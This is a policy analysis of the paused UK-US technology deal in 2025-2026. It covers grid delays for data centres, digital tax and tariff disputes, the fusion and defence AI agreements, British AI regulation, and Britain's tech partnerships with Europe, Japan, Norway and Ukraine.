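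Waits like these are common. Evans put the usual wait for a connection at three to eight years, and Hasell had seen offers with waits of up to 15. Speculation is part of the cause, because developers can hold a place in the queue for projects they may never build. According to figures from the energy regulator Ofgem, cited by Ingham, the demand with contracted connection offers grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, at least 80 of them for data centres. Britain's existing data centres have a capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts. In July 2026 Ofgem proposed that large data centre projects pay a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. A 100-megawatt project would pay between £24 million and £71 million, which it would get back once connected but lose if it left the queue early.

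### Whether the pause froze the money

Later events do not support some headlines from December 2025 that treated the American pause as a halt to the £31 billion. OpenAI blamed energy and regulation, Nscale blamed the grid, and neither mentioned the trade dispute or blamed local opposition. Data centres do face such opposition in places, and Evans assured MPs that the industry did not want to override local concerns. The timing does not fit a freeze either. OpenAI acted in April, about two months after the press reported that work on the memorandum had partly resumed, and Microsoft left Loughton ten months after the pause began.

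Microsoft said in September 2025 that its investment depended on planning, electricity capacity and regulation, and it credited the British government's work on them. All three are domestic matters.

Some activity continued despite the pause. Nscale, BT and Nvidia were going ahead in July with up to 14 megawatts of AI capacity at three existing BT sites, according to The Next Web, compared with the 90 megawatts planned for Loughton. At London Tech Week in June, the government announced new pledges from the chip company AMD and the data centre company Nebius. These pledges are also unaudited, so they are better evidence of companies' willingness to make announcements in Britain than of their spending.

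Nscale's business abroad is better evidence, because it shows that the company had a customer and could raise money. It put €695 million into a project in Portugal that will supply Microsoft with 66,000 GPUs, and in September 2026 it disclosed agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion, running until 2033. At Loughton, it had no electricity. British conditions do not explain all of Nscale's delays, however. Dina notes that its main site in Norway was also six months late, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running.

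The pause could still have made some companies more cautious, and those that depend on goodwill in Washington would have had little reason to say so. But no company is known to have cited the pause, and the delay at Loughton would have happened regardless of relations between the two governments. The memorandum offered only to explore joint work on AI infrastructure, which would not have sped up the Loughton connection.

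## Trade talks and UK AI policy in 2026

The two governments resumed part of their technology cooperation in 2026, starting with nuclear power and fusion, without settling the trade disputes that had led to the pause. President Trump twice threatened tariffs over digital taxes. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer, signalled that he would discuss the Digital Services Tax but is not known to have changed it. British AI policy also changed during the year, though mostly for reasons that had little to do with the deal.

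### The partial restart

In January Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, met Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, in Davos. On 25 February the Financial Times, citing several people briefed on the talks, reported that the two governments had tentatively restarted work on the technology deal. Senior officials had begun to discuss civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to a Reuters summary of the story. AI was not among the subjects Reuters listed, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

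The British government's account was more cautious. On 26 February the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that ministers were regularly discussing the deal with the US administration, "including on resuming work" on it. Work had presumably not resumed in full by then. Eight months later Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, still called the revival "partial" and described the talks on the Digital Services Tax and online safety as stalled.

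Nuclear power was an easy place to begin, because none of the American complaints reported in December were about reactors. But the operative clause applies to the whole memorandum and does not provide for starting one part before another. Neither government is known to have said that progress on the trade deal had become "substantive" by February. Officials seem to have picked subjects both sides wanted to work on and left the clause aside. This suggests that Washington had used the clause more as a bargaining tool than as a test Britain had to pass.

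Neither government is known to have announced the meetings that the memorandum's supporters had valued most, the ministerial working group and the first formal talks. Both were overdue by late September, counting from the signature.

### Tariff threats and a new prime minister

In April Trump threatened to "impose a big tariff on the UK" unless it dropped its digital tax, according to Lacey's article for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (2026). In late June he widened the threat to a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax, according to Ingham's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (2026). Kirkwood describes the June threat as aimed at countries "introducing" digital taxes, which might spare Britain because it has had one since 2020, but Ingham treats the British tax as a target.

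The threat was far larger than anything at stake in the technology deal. A British car worth £30,000 imported into the United States within the quota currently incurs a tariff of £3,000. At 100% the tariff would be £30,000, and the main British gain from the trade deal of May 2025 would disappear. *UK firms 'bracing for change' as Trump revives tariff threat* (Koopman, 2026) reports that business groups warned a dispute over large technology companies could cost manufacturers billions. A tariff on that scale could easily cost British exporters more than the Treasury collects from the tax, and it would also hurt companies that do not pay the tax.

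Burnham inherited this dispute when he became prime minister. According to Kirkwood, he had suggested before taking office that he would enforce regulation more strongly and drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism". Kirkwood finds his approach since then more scattered. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats tried to reassure the Trump administration that he would not target American technology companies, PoliticsHome reported in *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

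In August the administration warned that its 100% tariff threat was "not a bluff". Britain then signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax, which Ventura (2026) called a concession in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. The concession was small. According to Politico's account, which Kirkwood cites, the government would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one was in place, as the Treasury had already said in its November 2025 review. The willingness to discuss the tax was not new either, because Starmer's government had considered cutting it during the 2025 tariff talks. The promised replacement is also distant, because the international talks meant to produce it have not led to an agreement, as both British campaigners and American critics of the tax say.

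Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026) reported a different obstacle, which Greer raised on 4 September. He said that Britain's alignment with the European Union was complicating efforts to expand the trade deal. This was a broader version of the 2025 dispute over food standards, and it was harder for Burnham to settle because he wanted closer relations with the EU for their own sake.

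### The September agreements

Despite these disputes, the two governments announced new technology agreements twice in September. The first announcement covered two agreements due to be signed at the Global Fusion Summit in London on 14 September, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). One sets up a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a US national laboratory, to apply AI to fusion research. The other is a joint statement on regulating fusion energy.

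The agreements cover subjects from the memorandum, in which the governments name fusion as a topic for joint AI research and plan to share facilities and data. The summit also resembles the one that officials had reportedly discussed in February. But the department presented it as building on Britain's own fusion budget and on the "golden age" nuclear deal, the nuclear cooperation that the two countries announced in September 2025. The agreements carry out work described there in the memorandum, although the governments could have signed them without it.

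Unlike the eight AI items in the memorandum, the defence agreement concerns the armed forces. Burnham unveiled it in New York on 22 September, the day he was due to meet Trump for the first time. *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the agreement links Britain's £100 million Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the US Department of War. The two bodies are to speed up the use of compatible AI and autonomous systems, including to protect airspace, sea lanes and critical infrastructure.

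The defence agreement came about five weeks after the "not a bluff" warning. Washington could evidently keep a trade dispute separate from technology cooperation when it wanted the cooperation enough. The December 2025 pause therefore looks more like a choice to apply pressure where it would do the US little harm than the result of a rule that trade must come first.

### The Budget of October 2026

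The Budget of 28 October is not known to have changed the Digital Services Tax, but the chancellor, John Healey, did place a new obligation on some of the companies that pay it. Online marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay will have to collect value added tax from the sellers who use them, according to *Healey funds high street tax cuts with raid on gambling firms* (Armstrong and Koopman, 2026). The measure targets tax avoidance by sellers and does not add to the platforms' own tax bills, but it suggests that the government was willing to risk annoying these companies.

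Two days later, in *Burnham blusters but delivers lacklustre Budget*, Lacey (2026) welcomed the measure but complained that Healey had not raised taxes on the marketplaces' profits. Tax Justice UK had spent September campaigning to save the Digital Services Tax, so it would probably have led with any cut to it. By early December neither government was known to have announced a settlement on the tax, and Trump was not known to have imposed the 100% tariff on Britain.

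### AI testing and regulation

The British and American AI testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, cooperate under a separate memorandum of April 2024. The pause did not apply to the memorandum, and neither government has publicly said that the pause interrupted the institutes' joint work. Koopman describes the defence pact as taking the two countries' cooperation "beyond AI research and safety", which implies that cooperation in those areas was continuing, but a passing remark in a news report is weak evidence. The pause is more likely to have delayed what the Technology Prosperity Deal added, such as staff exchanges and shared work on measurement. It is unclear whether either has begun.

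The memorandum's "pro-innovation" wording is consistent with Britain's delay in legislating on AI but cannot have caused it, because the delay came first. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but ministers had not introduced a bill when Starmer and Trump met at Chequers. The Guardian had reported in February 2025, seven months before the memorandum was signed, that ministers were holding the bill back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. If so, a wish to please Washington was already affecting British AI law by then.

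In mid-February 2026, while the deal was still paused, Starmer announced that the government would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, some of which had fallen outside the Act. This went against American wishes, and Kirkwood thinks that online safety rules may be even more contentious in Washington than digital taxes. The timing suggests that reviving the deal was not the government's top priority.

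The record on competition policy is more mixed. Kirkwood notes that critics accused Starmer's government of weakening regulators to look friendly to business. The chair of the Competition and Markets Authority stepped down in January 2025 after ministers intervened, but that was also before the deal. In October 2025, within five weeks of the Chequers signing, the authority designated Google and Apple as having "strategic market status", which allows it to set rules for how they treat customers and competitors. The deal did not stop the authority from taking this step, which both American companies opposed.

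No minister is known to have attributed any of these decisions to the technology deal, but that is weak evidence that the deal had no influence, because ministers might not admit to softening a rule to please the United States. The timing of the decisions is better evidence. British regulation tightened in some areas and stalled in others both before and after the pause.

### European and other partners

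On 5 June, Peter Kyle, then business and trade secretary, told a conference in Brussels that Britain and the EU should consider a technology partnership like the one with the United States, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026). Kyle wanted the EU to move faster and pointed out that Britain had reached its American deal in three months. The United States suspended that deal less than three months after agreeing to it.

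Several agreements followed:

| Date in 2026 | Partner | What the governments announced |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Japan | Frontier Technology Partnership |
| 24 August | Ukraine | Declaration of intent on an AI partnership |
| 9 October (reported) | Germany | Industrial Tech Corridor for AI companies and manufacturers; about €20 million for joint quantum research |
| 12 November | Norway | Statement of intent on AI, covering computing, defence and model testing |
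| 20 November | European Union | Plan for a digital partnership in 2027 |

The German arrangement is the most commercial of these. It is backed by Bosch, Siemens, Allianz and RWE and is meant to give young AI companies industrial customers in both countries (Woollacott, 2026, *UK and Germany target deeper tech collaboration with expanded deal*). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described it as a step towards "digital sovereignty". The quantum funding is tiny compared with the £31 billion of American pledges, but it is public money that the two governments have said they will share, whereas the memorandum with the United States commits no public money.

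The Norwegian statement is a closer comparison to the memorandum. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments plan for AISI to exchange testing methods and knowledge of advanced models with its counterpart, AI Norway, and for their military AI bodies to cooperate. Like the memorandum, the statement creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources. Unlike the memorandum, it does not make the work wait for progress on trade. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade coordinates the work for Britain, and its name combines responsibilities that two departments held in September 2025. A single department for both subjects could make it easier for Britain to coordinate its technology and trade talks, or easier for a partner to link them.

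The EU partnership is still only a plan. It could cover AI safety, quantum computing, digital wallets and secure communications, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026), but the two sides have yet to settle its structure. Their leaders said that they would cooperate while "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". That phrase offers Britain some protection against having to copy EU technology law, which some American companies in Britain had feared.

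Most of the entries in the table had origins other than the pause, though Kyle's proposal does take the American deal as its model. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) traces the new relationship to the first EU–UK summit in May 2025, four months before the Chequers signing. The German corridor extends an existing science partnership, and the Norwegian statement builds on a declaration of December 2024. Japan and Britain had been signing technology agreements for years, as the Prime Minister's Office's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026) recounts. Support for Ukraine is enough to explain the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026). Burnham's wish to repair relations with the EU after Brexit probably did more than the pause to encourage the European agreements, although American unreliability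 must have strengthened his case.

Nor did Britain turn away from the United States. It made its defence AI agreement with Washington between the Ukrainian and German announcements.

### The argument over dependence

Kirkwood argues that Starmer's government rested its hopes for AI on American investment and accepted one arrangement after another with American companies, which left Britain reliant on infrastructure that others control. She also warns that talks on reviving the deal could lead ministers to trade away their power to regulate, because Washington wants changes to British tax and online safety law. She doubts that Britain gains enough from the deal to justify the risk.

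On 21 September Tom Wills, director of the Trade Justice Movement, and the leaders of more than 20 other groups wrote to Burnham and Healey. Their letter, Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), urges the government to keep the tax, extend it to AI companies and prevent trade negotiations with the United States from limiting Britain's freedom to set taxes. The signatories expect the tax to raise more than £5 billion over the current Parliament. They blame the United States for derailing the international talks that were supposed to make national digital taxes unnecessary. Britain has promised to drop the tax after a global agreement, so if the signatories are right, the United States has helped to prolong the tax it objects to.

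Ministers argue that the partnership brings investment, jobs and research that Britain could not easily get alone. Kyle said in June that the technology deal had led to £300 billion of commercial activity across the Atlantic. That figure is not a credible measure of what the memorandum achieved, because it is larger than the White House's two-way total for the whole state visit, about £257 billion, which covered far more than technology.

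The case for research cooperation is stronger, though ministers overstate it too. When the fusion agreements came out, the energy minister Michael Shanks spoke of more than 10,000 British jobs by 2030. But Britain is also spending £2.5 billion of its own money on fusion over five years, so the American agreements can account for only some of those jobs. The department gave figures for smaller projects it announced the same day, such as a £2.63 million collaboration on fusion materials, but none for the two agreements with the United States. Princeton offers expertise, a real benefit that is hard to measure in jobs.

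Kirkwood is right about Britain's dependence, but the memorandum explains only a small part of it. American companies dominate the most advanced AI, as Koopman observes, and British users would depend on them even if Starmer and Trump had signed nothing. AISI mostly studies models that American companies build. Stargate UK, one of the stalled projects, showed how little control Britain had over an American company's plans, but it adds nothing to Britain's reliance on American computing while it remains on hold. The defence pact could matter more than the memorandum or the stalled projects. Armed forces that build their systems to work with American AI may find it hard to change supplier, and if relations worsened they would have more to lose than a ministerial working group.

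The trade talks give more support than the technology deal to the fear that Britain would bargain over its domestic policy. Under American pressure, Britain agreed in December 2025 to pay more for new medicines, and Starmer's government came close to cutting the Digital Services Tax in exchange for lower tariffs. Trump had threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations in a presidential memorandum of February 2025, so this pressure predated the Technology Prosperity Deal. The deal's operative clause gave Washington one more thing to withhold, but this does not seem to have added much leverage, because Britain kept both the tax and the Online Safety Act throughout the pause. The only known movement on the tax in 2026 came in August, after a threat to British exports that was unrelated to the technology deal.
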